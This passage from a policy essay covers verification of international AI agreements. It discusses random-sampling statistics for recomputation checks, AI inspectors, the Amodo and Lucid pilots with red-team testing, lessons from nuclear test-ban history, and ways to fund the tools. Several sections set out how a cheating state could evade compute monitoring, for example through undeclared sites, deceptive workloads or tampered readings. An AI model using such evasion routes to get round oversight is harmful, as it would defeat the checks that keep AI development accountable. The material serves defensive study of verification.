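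Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He offers the design as a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. Recomputation works only if a second run gives the same answer as the first, but AI software often allows small differences between runs. In the LessWrong discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one commenter called removing these differences everywhere a "stack-wide re-engineering nightmare" and predicted that the burden would drive serious work onto unmonitored machines. Another replied that identical results are normal when the conditions are fixed. Tests on a busy commercial system would be a better guide than either opinion.

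Even a perfect match between the two runs confirms only that the prover ran the declared program. Somebody still has to decide whether that program counts as forbidden training. Baker and colleagues want tests that would detect code and data designed to mislead a partial re-run. They also consider it an open problem to show from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran *only* the job its owner claimed.

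The sealed cluster may eventually become unnecessary, as Cankaya would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical. These cryptographic proofs show that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. They were among the subjects at *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), where the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together over 100 researchers and engineers in May. That is more than the roughly 50 specialists the Institute for Progress counted, although many attendees probably work mainly on other things.

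### What 300 random checks can show

The verifier does not need to re-run everything. Suppose that 1% of the declared jobs are false and the verifier checks 300 at random. Each choice has a 99% chance of landing on an honest job, so the chance of catching at least one false job is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. The total number of jobs hardly matters, and 300 checks work about as well on ten million jobs as on a hundred thousand. If the prover goes on cheating at the same rate and the verifier checks another 300 the next month, the chance of escaping both times is about 0.24%.

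The proportion of false jobs matters much more. If 0.1% of jobs are false, 300 checks have only about a 26% chance of finding one, and the verifier needs roughly 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. This may be tolerable for a ban on large training runs, which need so much computing that they would be hard to fit into a tiny fraction of a site's work. It is a much bigger problem for a ban on certain uses of a permitted model. If ten requests in a million are forbidden, 300 checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding one.

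The 95% figure also assumes that a check never misses a false job. If it misses half of them, the figure drops to about 78%. If one in a thousand honest jobs fails a check because of a hardware fault or a bug, 300 checks will raise at least one false alarm about 26% of the time when nobody is cheating. Cankaya worries that a cheat could blame a malfunction, and that a verifier who treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. He wants the parties to find out in advance which faults are common and agree on how to investigate them.

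As Cankaya points out, a state that wants to cheat in secret has to avoid detection every time, so a verification system that misses some violations can still deter it, much as in Coe and Vaynman's model.

None of this arithmetic applies to undeclared sites. The verifier draws its 300 jobs from the traffic at listed data centres, so a job somewhere else has no chance of selection. A state could run 95% of its chips honestly at listed sites, train a forbidden model on the other 5%, and pass 300 checks or 300,000. (Hidden work at a *listed* site is riskier for the cheat, because the taps record whatever goes in and out and the prover has to explain it.)

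To limit what happens elsewhere, the verifier has to account for the chips themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips, partly through manufacturers' customer records. The Project calculates that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. If 5% were missed instead, a cheating state would have more than three times as many chips and would presumably need much less time.

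### AI systems as inspectors

Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day, even if it samples sparsely. People could not read that much, and no prover would want a rival's staff reading its customers' conversations. So he proposes that AI agents inside the sealed cluster do the screening. An agent would receive the text, code and manifest of a sampled job and return a verdict in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

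An inspector that understands the content of the work could catch violations that meters and recomputation cannot. Cankaya thinks the hardest case is a permitted model doing forbidden work, such as helping with fraud or a covert influence campaign. A re-run would match the original exactly, so only such an inspector could detect the violation. Verifying a limit on using AI to automate AI research would require the same kind of inspector.

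An AI inspector can judge only what it reads, and the same code may serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose. The two sides may also disagree about borderline jobs. Each side would run the screening on its own computer and release a result only if the computers agreed, so inspectors with slightly different standards could cause frequent investigations. Cankaya points out that because the prover keeps the old records, the verifier can ask for last year's data and check it with newer inspectors, which means a cheat risks being caught later. For now, this kind of AI inspection is an idea, with no published test against a hostile government.

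### Interviews and whistleblowers

People are the only source of evidence here that needs no new technology. A whistleblower programme gives staff a protected, confidential way to report a violation. In interviews, the verifier questions staff and compares their answers. Both methods can uncover what no tap would record, such as a secret site, because engineers know where they and their colleagues work. Both methods can also expose more than intended, so Baker and colleagues recommend keeping whistleblowing narrow in scope and out of public view.

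Neither method can show that no secret project exists. How well they work depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. Suppose that each participant has a 0.5% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is then about 92% with 500 participants and about 22% with 50. The 0.5% is invented, and the independence is doubtful because fear of the same police may keep them all silent. If AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people and both methods will become less effective.

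Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as ready to implement but say it is unclear how effective they would be. They say much the same of interviews, and add that better lie detection might help but could be abused.

### How far the approaches back each other up

According to Baker and colleagues, each of the six approaches, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and when used together, some would catch violations that others missed. If three approaches each independently missed half of all violations, together they would miss only one in eight.

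The failures would not be entirely unrelated, because both the taps and the sensors probably need a trusted cluster to analyse what they record. A flaw in that cluster would undermine both approaches. Interviews and whistleblowers fail for different reasons, so they usefully complement hardware even if they are weak by themselves. But the redundancy that Baker and colleagues describe depends on research that has not yet succeeded. A state that signed today would rely mostly on people and on its own intelligence services.

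The remaining research problems are as much about construction and security as about AI. Somebody has to build small clusters that both sides can guard, enclosures that reveal tampering, and taps that can be manufactured in quantity. Baker and colleagues also ask for funding, pilot programmes and red teams, experts who try to break a system before an enemy does. They caution that a model could still be dangerous even if a verifier confirmed beyond doubt that its training computation was below a limit set by the rules.

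### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

Two companies have begun combining verification tools. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

Amodo Design has published results for one supporting part, memory wiping, which is meant to assure a verifier that a machine is not storing anything left over from secret work. In *Memory Wipes*, the prover fills the machine's memory with values calculated from a number the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations, with a time limit too short for the prover to recalculate a missing value. If the right answers come back in time, the values must have been in memory, which leaves no room for anything else.

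The first practical version ran on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. Larger machines are harder to wipe because the prover has to calculate far more values than it ends up storing. The basic method would have taken about 61 hours for 130 gigabytes. Amodo made it faster by splitting the memory into chunks. It tested the faster method on its H200 hardware and estimated that one tray of Nvidia's newer, larger GB200 system would take about 43 minutes.

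That figure leaves out the disks. Amodo's test disk slowed sharply once its fast section was full, and at the slower speed, wiping the tray's 15 terabytes could take over 24 hours. Wiping a tray once a week would then take up about a seventh of its working time, compared with less than half a percent without the disks. Amodo is looking at wiping disks in parallel and at keeping them outside the trays. It also had to correct its first published timings, which had left out part of a security requirement. That correction is a reason to treat single results with some care, since the field is small and few people check each other's work.

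The other pilot focuses on attacking the verification equipment. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100 chips each, in a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads on them. The equipment is supposed to provide evidence of where the chips are, how their owner is using them, and which model they have loaded. The institute's red team decides how to attack it, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. The parties agree on publication rules before testing begins, so that failures are published too.

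Lucid has set targets for the 18-month project but has not yet reported results against them. It aims to estimate computation from power use with an error of 10% or less, detect unauthorised movement of the chips and excessive network traffic, and fix every serious vulnerability that the red team finds. A 10% error would be a good result on 16 chips, but at a site with 100,000 it could leave the work of 10,000 chips unaccounted for, so a meter would need to be used with other tools.

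The two pilots take different approaches. Lucid's first configuration uses the security features of commercial chips, which Cankaya does not trust for use between rival powers, but it cross-checks them against other evidence and never stores the full traffic. Amodo's pilot, which uses taps and recomputation, is closer to the Berkeley design. Lucid Computing acknowledges that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that the system cannot verify what happens on machines without Lucid's equipment.

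Lucid also cites the grades in Amodo's situation report on the technology for classifying workloads by recomputation. Work on the algorithms has progressed significantly, but the security of recomputation servers, the proper installation of taps, and physical security and audits are "not on track". Red-teaming of recomputation has not started. Most of the remaining work is turning the method into equipment that a hostile engineer cannot defeat.

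### How long the rest would take

The published lead times range from almost nothing to several years, largely because they refer to different things.

| What would be ready | Stated time | Who says so | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to count and examine chips | Almost immediately | MIRI | Current technology, but states must grant access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues | Effectiveness unclear |
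| Retrofitted taps and recomputation | Weeks or months to deploy | Cankaya | A design requirement, with existing parts and supply chains |
| A 16-chip system that a red team has attacked | 18 months | Lucid Computing | A project schedule; scaling up comes afterwards |
| Monitoring of licensed data centres in *AI 2040* | 1 to 2 years | Astral Codex Ten, on the AI Futures Project's verification supplement | A scenario with an unusually far-sighted American government |
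| Verification of rules on AI in data centres | A few years | Harack and colleagues | "Serious efforts"; some agreements could use existing hardware |
| Sophisticated on-chip verification | A few years | The UN board | Includes development and installation |

Cankaya's "weeks or months" is the figure most likely to mislead, because it describes only how quickly a finished design should go into existing data centres. He adopts it because new AI hardware has lead times of years. The estimate of one to two years comes with no stated budget or staff, and the writer who reports it contributed to *Plan A* and has recommended grants to organisations developing the technology. Most of these forecasters want the tools to exist, and their forecasts can't be checked against past results because nobody has yet completed such a system.

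Some delays come from a lack of authority rather than from engineering problems. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools used by international nuclear inspectors and asked, among other things, whether an AI version of each could be ready within a year. She rates a public database of news, patents and shipping information as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She gives a low feasibility rating to a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre, although it is technically much simpler than a network tap, because it needs a central body with the power to demand it.

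If a political window lasts 6 to 12 months and serious funding starts the day it opens, interviews and site visits could be ready in time, provided governments agree on access. A system that takes one year to build would be ready just as a 12-month window closed. One that takes two years would be 12 to 18 months late, and one that takes three would be 24 to 30 months late. Waiting for demand therefore works only if people and simple inspections can check the agreement well enough without taps, recomputation or new chips.

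Part of the work can wait, though. If engineers had already built a complete system and tested it against attacks, only manufacturing and installation would remain, and these might fit into the window if Cankaya's target is realistic. Governments might also sign before the equipment was in every data centre if tests had convinced both sides that it worked. A funder with limited money would do better to pay for designs and hostile testing now and leave mass production until a government asks for it.

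More money during the window would shorten some of these times, but a red team still needs a finished system to attack, and its builders then need time to repair it. There also might not be much warning. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or alarming experimental results could push rivals into rapid cooperation, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did.

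## Whether tools or treaties came first in arms control

Governments have signed arms treaties they could not verify and built verification tools for treaties that never came into force. The most useful precedent for AI is the effort to ban nuclear tests. Seismologists and diplomats worked on it for almost four decades, and the dates show whether tools or treaties came first at each stage.

### The 1958 conference and Project Vela

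Public alarm over fallout led to the nuclear test ban talks. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with more force than its designers had expected. The fallout contaminated 236 Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. By the spring of 1958, President Eisenhower and the Soviet leadership were exchanging letters about a halt to testing, according to *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Schmalberger, 1991), a history written for the UN's disarmament research institute. The two sides agreed to first ask scientists whether monitoring could detect a secret test.

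Experts from eight countries met in Geneva on 1 July 1958. In less than two months they designed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships to detect sound, radio and seismic waves and collect radioactive dust. With 30 specialists at each post, the network would have employed about 5,000 people. The experts called it "technically feasible". On 22 August Eisenhower invited the other nuclear powers to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and talks opened on 31 October.

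Nobody ever built the network. Its weakest part was the detection of underground tests, because the experts had data from only one, the American Rainier test of September 1957. Rainier had a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 400 kilometres away, then corrected the figure to 3,700 kilometres after scientists protested.

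Once the talks began, the American delegation presented data from newer tests. Explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed, and a state might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 by setting off its bomb in a large cavity. The Soviet delegation had agreed to negotiate on the basis of the experts' report and refused to consider the new data, so in the short run better science made a deal harder to reach.

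Much of the argument was about on-site inspections. The experts expected their network to identify about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of the rest. Soviet scientists estimated that there would be 20 of these unidentified events a year, and American scientists estimated 100. Checking 15% of them would have required three visits a year on the Soviet estimate and 15 on the American one. Better seismology could therefore replace some of the visits, which Moscow feared would be used for spying.

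On 2 September 1959 the US Department of Defense began a research programme, Vela, to improve the detection of foreign nuclear tests. Vela's goals were to detect smaller explosions, identify them more reliably and develop techniques for on-site inspection, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The government had spent $202 million on the seismic work by 1970. ARPA, the defence research agency now called DARPA, spent a further $262 million on seismic research between 1970 and 1987. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation. The annual budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979 before recovering to $18 million in 1982.

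Some of the early money paid for standard seismographs in other countries. Technicians installed the first in 1961 and had installed 52 by the following year, according to *Seismograph Diplomacy*, and the network eventually had 120 stations. The Americans presented it as basic science and did not fully disclose its surveillance purpose to the host countries. The Soviet Union, China and France stayed out, so the network had to monitor them from outside their borders.

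The Pentagon started the Vela programme almost four years before the 1963 test ban. DARPA's *Vela*, an entry in the agency's online timeline, nevertheless describes the programme as supporting that treaty, and some proposals for a Vela-like AI programme make the same connection. The confusion probably comes from Vela's first satellites, which went into orbit soon after the signing and watched for the kinds of test the treaty had just banned. Vela's seismic research mainly concerned underground tests, which the treaty allowed.

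Vela is therefore a precedent for funding tools before a treaty exists. It is weaker evidence that a government will fund them when nobody is negotiating, because the test-ban talks had already been running for ten months. Unlike AI verification so far, Vela also had a clear customer. *VELA UNIFORM, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a paper written just over two years into the talks, states that American policy was to sign a ban only if an effective control system could police it.

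### The 1963 ban left out underground tests

By early 1963 the two sides were not far apart on inspections. The Soviet Union offered two or three a year, and the United States, which had once wanted 28, asked for seven. They never agreed on a number. In July, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and agreed in ten days on a narrower ban. The Partial Test Ban, signed on 5 August, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal as long as the radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders.

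The treaty contained no inspection provisions because each side could watch for the banned explosions with its own instruments. The United States had first suggested this approach in February 1960, when it proposed banning only the tests it thought anyone could monitor. On this account, the negotiators limited the ban to tests that the available tools could detect.

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary at the time, later gave a different explanation. In a passage that Schmalberger quotes, he said the administration gave up a complete ban because President Kennedy had concluded that it would not get the two-thirds vote it needed in the Senate, not because it was impossible to negotiate or verify. The two explanations may overlap, since senators who disliked a complete ban could cite doubts about verification as their reason.

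The narrower treaty solved the fallout problem, as radioactive deposits declined rapidly after 1963, but it did little to slow the arms race. Testing moved underground, and the number of tests went up. The public pressure that had led governments to negotiate also faded once the most visible harm had gone. An AI agreement that covered only what inspectors could easily count, such as large training runs, might have similar effects. Developers could switch to methods that the agreement left out, and governments would feel less pressure to negotiate a broader one.

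### The Threshold Test Ban

The next treaty came before the tools needed to verify it. In the summer of 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev were about to hold a summit, but their talks on long-range missiles were stuck. Their officials put together the Threshold Test Ban in five weeks so that the leaders would have an agreement to sign, which they did on 3 July. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons.

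The treaty required the two countries to exchange geological data so that each could estimate the size of the other's explosions. The United States then decided it could not rely on Soviet data it had no way of checking, and postponed ratification for 16 years.

The technical problem was converting a seismic signal into an estimate of the explosion's size. Seismologists use a formula of roughly this form:

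m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that have to be fitted to the test site. Hard rock transmits the shock better than soft rock, so a is higher. Suppose that b is 0.75 and an American analyst uses a value of a that is 0.3 too low for the Soviet site. The estimated yield will be too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a legal 100-kiloton test will look like an illegal one of 250 kilotons. (These numbers are illustrative.)

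American seismologists had recorded Soviet tests that seemed to exceed the limit. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences began a private project to set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. Their measurements explained the earlier recordings by showing that the rock there was considerably harder than at the American site in Nevada. Schmalberger credits the project with giving significant impetus to the official negotiations, which ran from 1987 to 1990.

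In those negotiations the Americans wanted to measure explosions at the test site itself. Their method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The Soviet side argued that distant seismic stations were good enough. To settle the matter, the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. Scientists from both countries attended a test in Nevada and another at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan, and used both methods on explosions close to 150 kilotons.

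The leaders signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and it entered into force that December. It allowed measurements at the test site, inspections for tests above 35 kilotons, and monitoring from three seismic stations inside each country.

The sequence is encouraging for anyone who hopes that joint experiments on AI could lead to an agreement, and Amodo cites it, along with Vela, as a model. But the 150-kiloton limit that the two governments had worked so hard to verify constrained them very little. Many observers thought they had chosen it because their designers had already moved on to smaller warheads. Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985 and soon suspended Soviet tests. Without that political change, American environmentalists would probably not have been allowed near the site.

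### The Group of Scientific Experts

The clearest case of tools coming before a treaty began with two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman. After a meeting of seismologists in Geneva in July 1973, they concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate and a consistent agenda. The UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, on 22 July 1976.

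The group could design and test a monitoring network but had no authority to negotiate a ban. Console, an Italian seismologist who belonged to it from the start, describes how the work grew. In the early trials, analysts read their seismograms by eye and sent the results by telex over the network that weather services used. Three worldwide tests followed:

- In 1984, stations exchanged short summaries of the signals they had detected.
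- In 1991, they also exchanged full recordings, which experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed.
- From January 1995 to February 2000, more than 50 countries took part in running a prototype of the final system. Its data centre in Arlington catalogued 99,212 events.

The scientists could use data from daily earthquakes for these tests, so nobody had to explode a bomb. They also kept working through years without serious talks. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had suspended negotiations on a complete ban in 1980, four years before the scientists' first worldwide test.

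Negotiations on a complete ban finally opened in 1994. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute has published, the negotiators had to take the group's work into account. The group held its last meeting in August 1996, and governments began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the next month. The treaty's seismic network grew directly out of the group's prototype. The networks that detect sound in the air and oceans and sample the air for radioactive particles followed the same model, and many of the scientists went to work for the new organisation in Vienna.

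The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so, but its monitoring system is already operating. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the system has a planned network of about 300 sensor stations and detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Its operators' verification budget was about $100 million in 2020. A tool can evidently be worth running without a binding treaty, at least when many governments want the information.

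### Biological weapons and the Trilateral Initiative

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate to verify compliance. The United States signed anyway. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so Washington thought it was giving up little. In the signing formula, a small L makes a low d acceptable.

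The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the convention gave them no right to send inspectors. The programme remained secret until defectors exposed it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

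From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol to repair the convention. It would have required declarations and visits to laboratories, but the United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk, which means they thought d was too low and s too high. After 29 years, the parties still had no agreed way to check compliance. The Threshold Test Ban also started with inadequate tools, but its parties had to measure only one quantity, at known test sites, whereas a secret biological weapons programme can look like a vaccine plant and could be anywhere.

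In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how inspectors could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. The plutonium's shape and composition could reveal how to build a bomb, so the inspectors could not be allowed to learn them. Engineers therefore designed an "information barrier". A detector measures the radiation from a sealed container, a shielded computer compares the readings with agreed thresholds, and the inspectors see only whether the container has passed.

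By the time the initiative ended in 2002, engineers had demonstrated prototypes and lawyers had drafted a model agreement. Neither government ever put the system into use. Both countries had new presidents by then, and neither made the project a priority. The work did not lead to a treaty, but later researchers on warhead verification built on it, and the sealed cluster in Cankaya's design for AI follows a similar principle.

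### What the cases can show about cause

Political change accompanied nearly every success, which makes it hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

| Negotiation | Condition of the tools | Political change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete test ban, 1958–63 | An untested design, weak on underground tests | Cuban missile crisis in 1962 | A ban on all but underground tests |
| Threshold Test Ban, 1974–90 | Disputed until the 1988 experiment | Gorbachev took power in 1985 | In force after 16 years |
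| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | The United States renounced the weapons in 1969 | Signed, then secretly violated |
| Complete test ban, 1994–96 | Two worldwide tests finished and a third under way | The Cold War had ended | Signed, but not in force |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | Working prototypes | New presidents in both countries | Never used |

The most informative periods are those in which only the tools or only the politics changed. Between 1980 and 1991 the Group of Scientific Experts made great progress, but the three governments did not resume their suspended talks on a complete ban. When the politics changed, they finished one in less than three years. This suggests that political change started the negotiations. The tested network may have helped the governments finish sooner or made the verification stronger, but there is no way to know what would have happened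 without the group.

Politics also affected the development of tools. The environmentalists needed Soviet permission to set up their stations, and the 1988 experiment required both governments to let each other's scientists into their test sites. Some technical progress that seems to have led to agreement may therefore have been an early result of better relations.

Schmalberger observes that governments could also use the verification issue to hide a lack of political will, and his chronology contains a possible example. In 1960 the United States offered to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. In 1972 Japan proposed a limit of 5.25, and the United States refused to negotiate because it considered verification inadequate. The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so a signal at Japan's limit would have been about three times as strong as one at the American limit, and easier to detect.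 By the start of 1972 the United States had also spent about $250 million on seismic research, nearly all of it since its 1960 offer. That offer included on-site inspections, which may explain part of the difference, but it is hard to believe that poor instruments were the whole reason for the refusal.

This supports the pessimists in Berkeley, who doubted that tools would change leaders' minds. It is weaker evidence against Cankaya's argument that tools matter once leaders want an agreement. In 1958, leaders wanted to negotiate and did so with only a design based on one underground explosion. In 1994, negotiators could watch a prototype being built while they talked. But the two negotiations were three decades apart, and much besides seismology had changed.

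### What Baker concludes for AI

Baker, who later helped compare six approaches to AI verification, studied how well nuclear verification had worked. He divided the agreements into those that aim to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, those that limit American and Russian arsenals, and those that ban nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure.

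IAEA inspectors working under weaker systems missed secret nuclear facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria had built, because the agreements then in use concentrated on the sites that states had declared. The success of the strongest systems is also less impressive than it sounds, since few states are known to have attempted serious cheating under them. The systems may have deterred cheating, or the states willing to accept strict inspection may have had less interest in cheating.

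The strongest verification systems grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections at first covered only research reactors, then every declared nuclear facility. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, they expanded in many countries to undeclared sites. The first agreements limiting American and Soviet missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and other national technical means because Moscow rejected inspections as a cover for espionage. The two countries accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and for long-range missiles in START I in 1991. In these cases, each round of agreement gave inspectors experience that made the next round easier to accept, so asking whether the tools or the treaty came first is slightly misleading.

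Baker draws "qualified optimism" about AI from this history. He recommends that engineers develop affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing secrets, and that governments set up a limited verification system that they can strengthen quickly when the opportunity arises. He argues that with these preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame.

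The nuclear record makes this plausible for secrecy in particular. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based, which is at least as sensitive as the address of a data centre. Under New START, the host draped a soft cover over a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing what they looked like. Baker's rough calculations also suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less.

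His optimism depends on the preparations succeeding, and the first of them is where AI verification has struggled most. Baker's 2023 study assumes that the leading chips will contain mechanisms that both sides trust, which Cankaya thinks rival powers are unlikely to achieve. (Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, though the views are his own.)

### Where the comparison breaks down

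A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, so the United States was able to improve its monitoring of Soviet tests for decades without Soviet permission, by supplying free seismographs to willing hosts elsewhere. Chips produce no comparable signal, so a verifier who wants to know what they are computing needs access to the building or its records. Baker draws a similar contrast with uranium centrifuges, which scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away. He sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

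Nuclear inspectors mostly counted and measured physical objects. AI inspectors may have to judge software, and nuclear arms control offers no precedent for that. The closest thing to one is the information barrier, which checked a lump of metal for a few fixed properties. Whether a training job breaks a rule is much less settled, and the answer may change as developers find new methods.

Governments also negotiated the nuclear treaties after Hiroshima had shown what the weapons could do. Baker thinks states are less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI because its dangers are more speculative, though he expects this to change if the risks become more pressing. Incidents since he wrote in 2023 have made some of those risks less speculative, but none has had nearly the effect of Hiroshima, or even of the Bikini test.

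Verification has some advantages in AI that it lacked in nuclear arms control. Many countries mine uranium, but one company makes most of the advanced chips, so a verifier has a better chance of accounting for the supply from the start. Engineers could also practise detecting violations by staging as many as they liked on a rented cluster, whereas seismologists had to wait for someone to detonate a bomb.

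They will need that advantage. The Group of Scientific Experts had 20 years before governments signed the treaty it was preparing for, and the physics of an underground explosion didn't change in that time. The computing power used in frontier training, by contrast, will grow about a thousandfold in five years if it keeps doubling every six months. A verification system designed around today's training runs could be out of date before a group working at the same pace as the Group of Scientific Experts finished its first worldwide test.

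## Research programmes paid for before any treaty

AI verification is unlikely to get the two decades that the seismologists had, so somebody would have to pay for the tools before any government needs them. In most industries, a customer says what it wants, pays for it, checks that it works and orders enough copies to justify a factory. Without a treaty, nobody does these jobs for AI verification. A philanthropist, a company or a government department could take on some of them, and which ones depends on how it spends the money.

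### Five ways to spend the money

| Method | What the funder does | What has been missing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grants | Pays a team in advance | Anyone to pay for research that has no sales in sight |
| Prizes | Names a problem and pays whoever solves it | A precise goal, and people from other fields |
| Shared test equipment | Provides AI servers for many teams to use | Machines that small teams cannot afford |
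| A full pilot facility | Builds a data centre with verification equipment throughout | Evidence for diplomats about cost and reliability |
| A promise to buy | Commits in advance to buying a number of working devices | An order large enough to justify a production line |

Grants and promises to buy also differ in who loses money when the work fails. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a firm could develop a network tap fit for a treaty for $20 million, with a 50% chance of success, and would earn $100 million from a working tap if a treaty required one. If the chance of such a treaty is 10%, the firm can expect to earn only $5 million, so it doesn't start. With a $20 million grant it does start, but the funder loses its money half the time. With a promise to buy, the funder pays only if the tap works, but the order would have to be worth more than $40 million to justify the firm's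 risk. Over many attempts, the two methods cost the funder about the same per working tap. A large manufacturer could accept either, but a start-up that doesn't have $20 million needs the grant.

Prizes work best for problems that are cheap to attempt. If five equally good teams compete, each can expect a fifth of the prize money. Teams that each spend $200,000 on software need a prize of at least $1 million to break even. If each had to buy a $3 million server rack first, the prize would have to exceed $15 million. Some people would accept less because they compete for prestige or out of curiosity, but few of them own the server rack they would need.

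A promise to buy a technology requires the buyer to specify exactly what it wants. The Institute for Progress describes how the US Department of Energy acts as a guaranteed customer for new power lines. The Department's $2.5 billion programme has supported nearly 1,000 miles of them. Engineers know what a power line has to do, but nobody can yet say how many taps a treaty would need or exactly what they should record, so an order placed today could be for the wrong device.

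### The Institute for Progress proposals

The Institute's August 2026 plan for verification research uses the other four methods. It consists of recommendations 7 to 11 in a list of 23 on automated AI research.

The first of the five is an AI Verification Consortium. Industry would run it with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. The consortium would first decide what it wants to be able to verify about AI workloads, and by when. It would then give grants, coordinate the other projects and inform American diplomats about possible verification measures.

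A philanthropist could set up such a consortium without any government, but the Institute gives three reasons for involving the US government. Competing AI companies may work closely together only if the government leads. Officials can say which checks an international agreement would need. Their participation from the start would also build confidence that the technology is viable. The second reason seems the strongest, because even a philanthropist who replaced the government's funding could not say what the government would be willing to sign.

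Official participation could instead reduce confidence abroad, a risk the Institute accepts for the sake of speed. A Chinese engineer who receives a device designed under an American agency will look for a back door, which is sensible given that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams in Iraq. Publishing the designs would help, as would using components simple enough for the other side to inspect or build itself, which is how Cankaya chose the parts for his system. But China would still have had no say in the design, and if it insisted on a different one, some of the development would have to start again.

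Small groups cannot afford server racks that cost over $3 million each or a prototyping cluster that might cost tens of millions, so the consortium would also provide these. The Institute hopes AI companies and large cloud providers would donate hardware. Teams could then tamper with the verification components and even break them, which the owner of a commercial data centre would be unlikely to allow on machines that serve customers.

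### Prizes and a contest in cheating

The Institute proposes two kinds of competition. The simpler kind would offer prizes for solving well-defined problems but provide no hardware. American law already lets federal agencies run prize competitions with private money, so CAISI could judge the entries while philanthropists paid the winners.

One suggested problem is to use readings of a data centre's power consumption, temperature and chip activity to work out whether it was training models or running them. Early evidence suggests this may be trivial when nobody is hiding anything. The Institute therefore wants the prizes to reward methods that still work when the operator disguises its workloads or tampers with the readings.

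Another research programme would aim to speed up zero-knowledge proofs, which are still far too slow for frontier AI. ZPrize, an industry-funded competition, has paid out more than $4 million for faster proofs. Average gains ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold, with a 150-fold gain in one category, and the entrants' work is open-source. Even gains of this size may not be enough. If, hypothetically, a proof took 10,000 times as long as the job it checked, an 11.3-fold improvement would still leave it taking nearly 900 times as long.

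The second competition would be much more ambitious, and Lucid Computing is among the groups developing the idea. It would work roughly like this:

1. AI companies and governments tell the consortium what kinds of agreement they might want in future.
2. Teams from national AI institutes, companies or elsewhere submit verification systems. Expert judges look for weaknesses on paper and choose the best.
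3. Each chosen team gets a development budget and full control of a small cluster that draws less than a megawatt, and runs real AI workloads on it.
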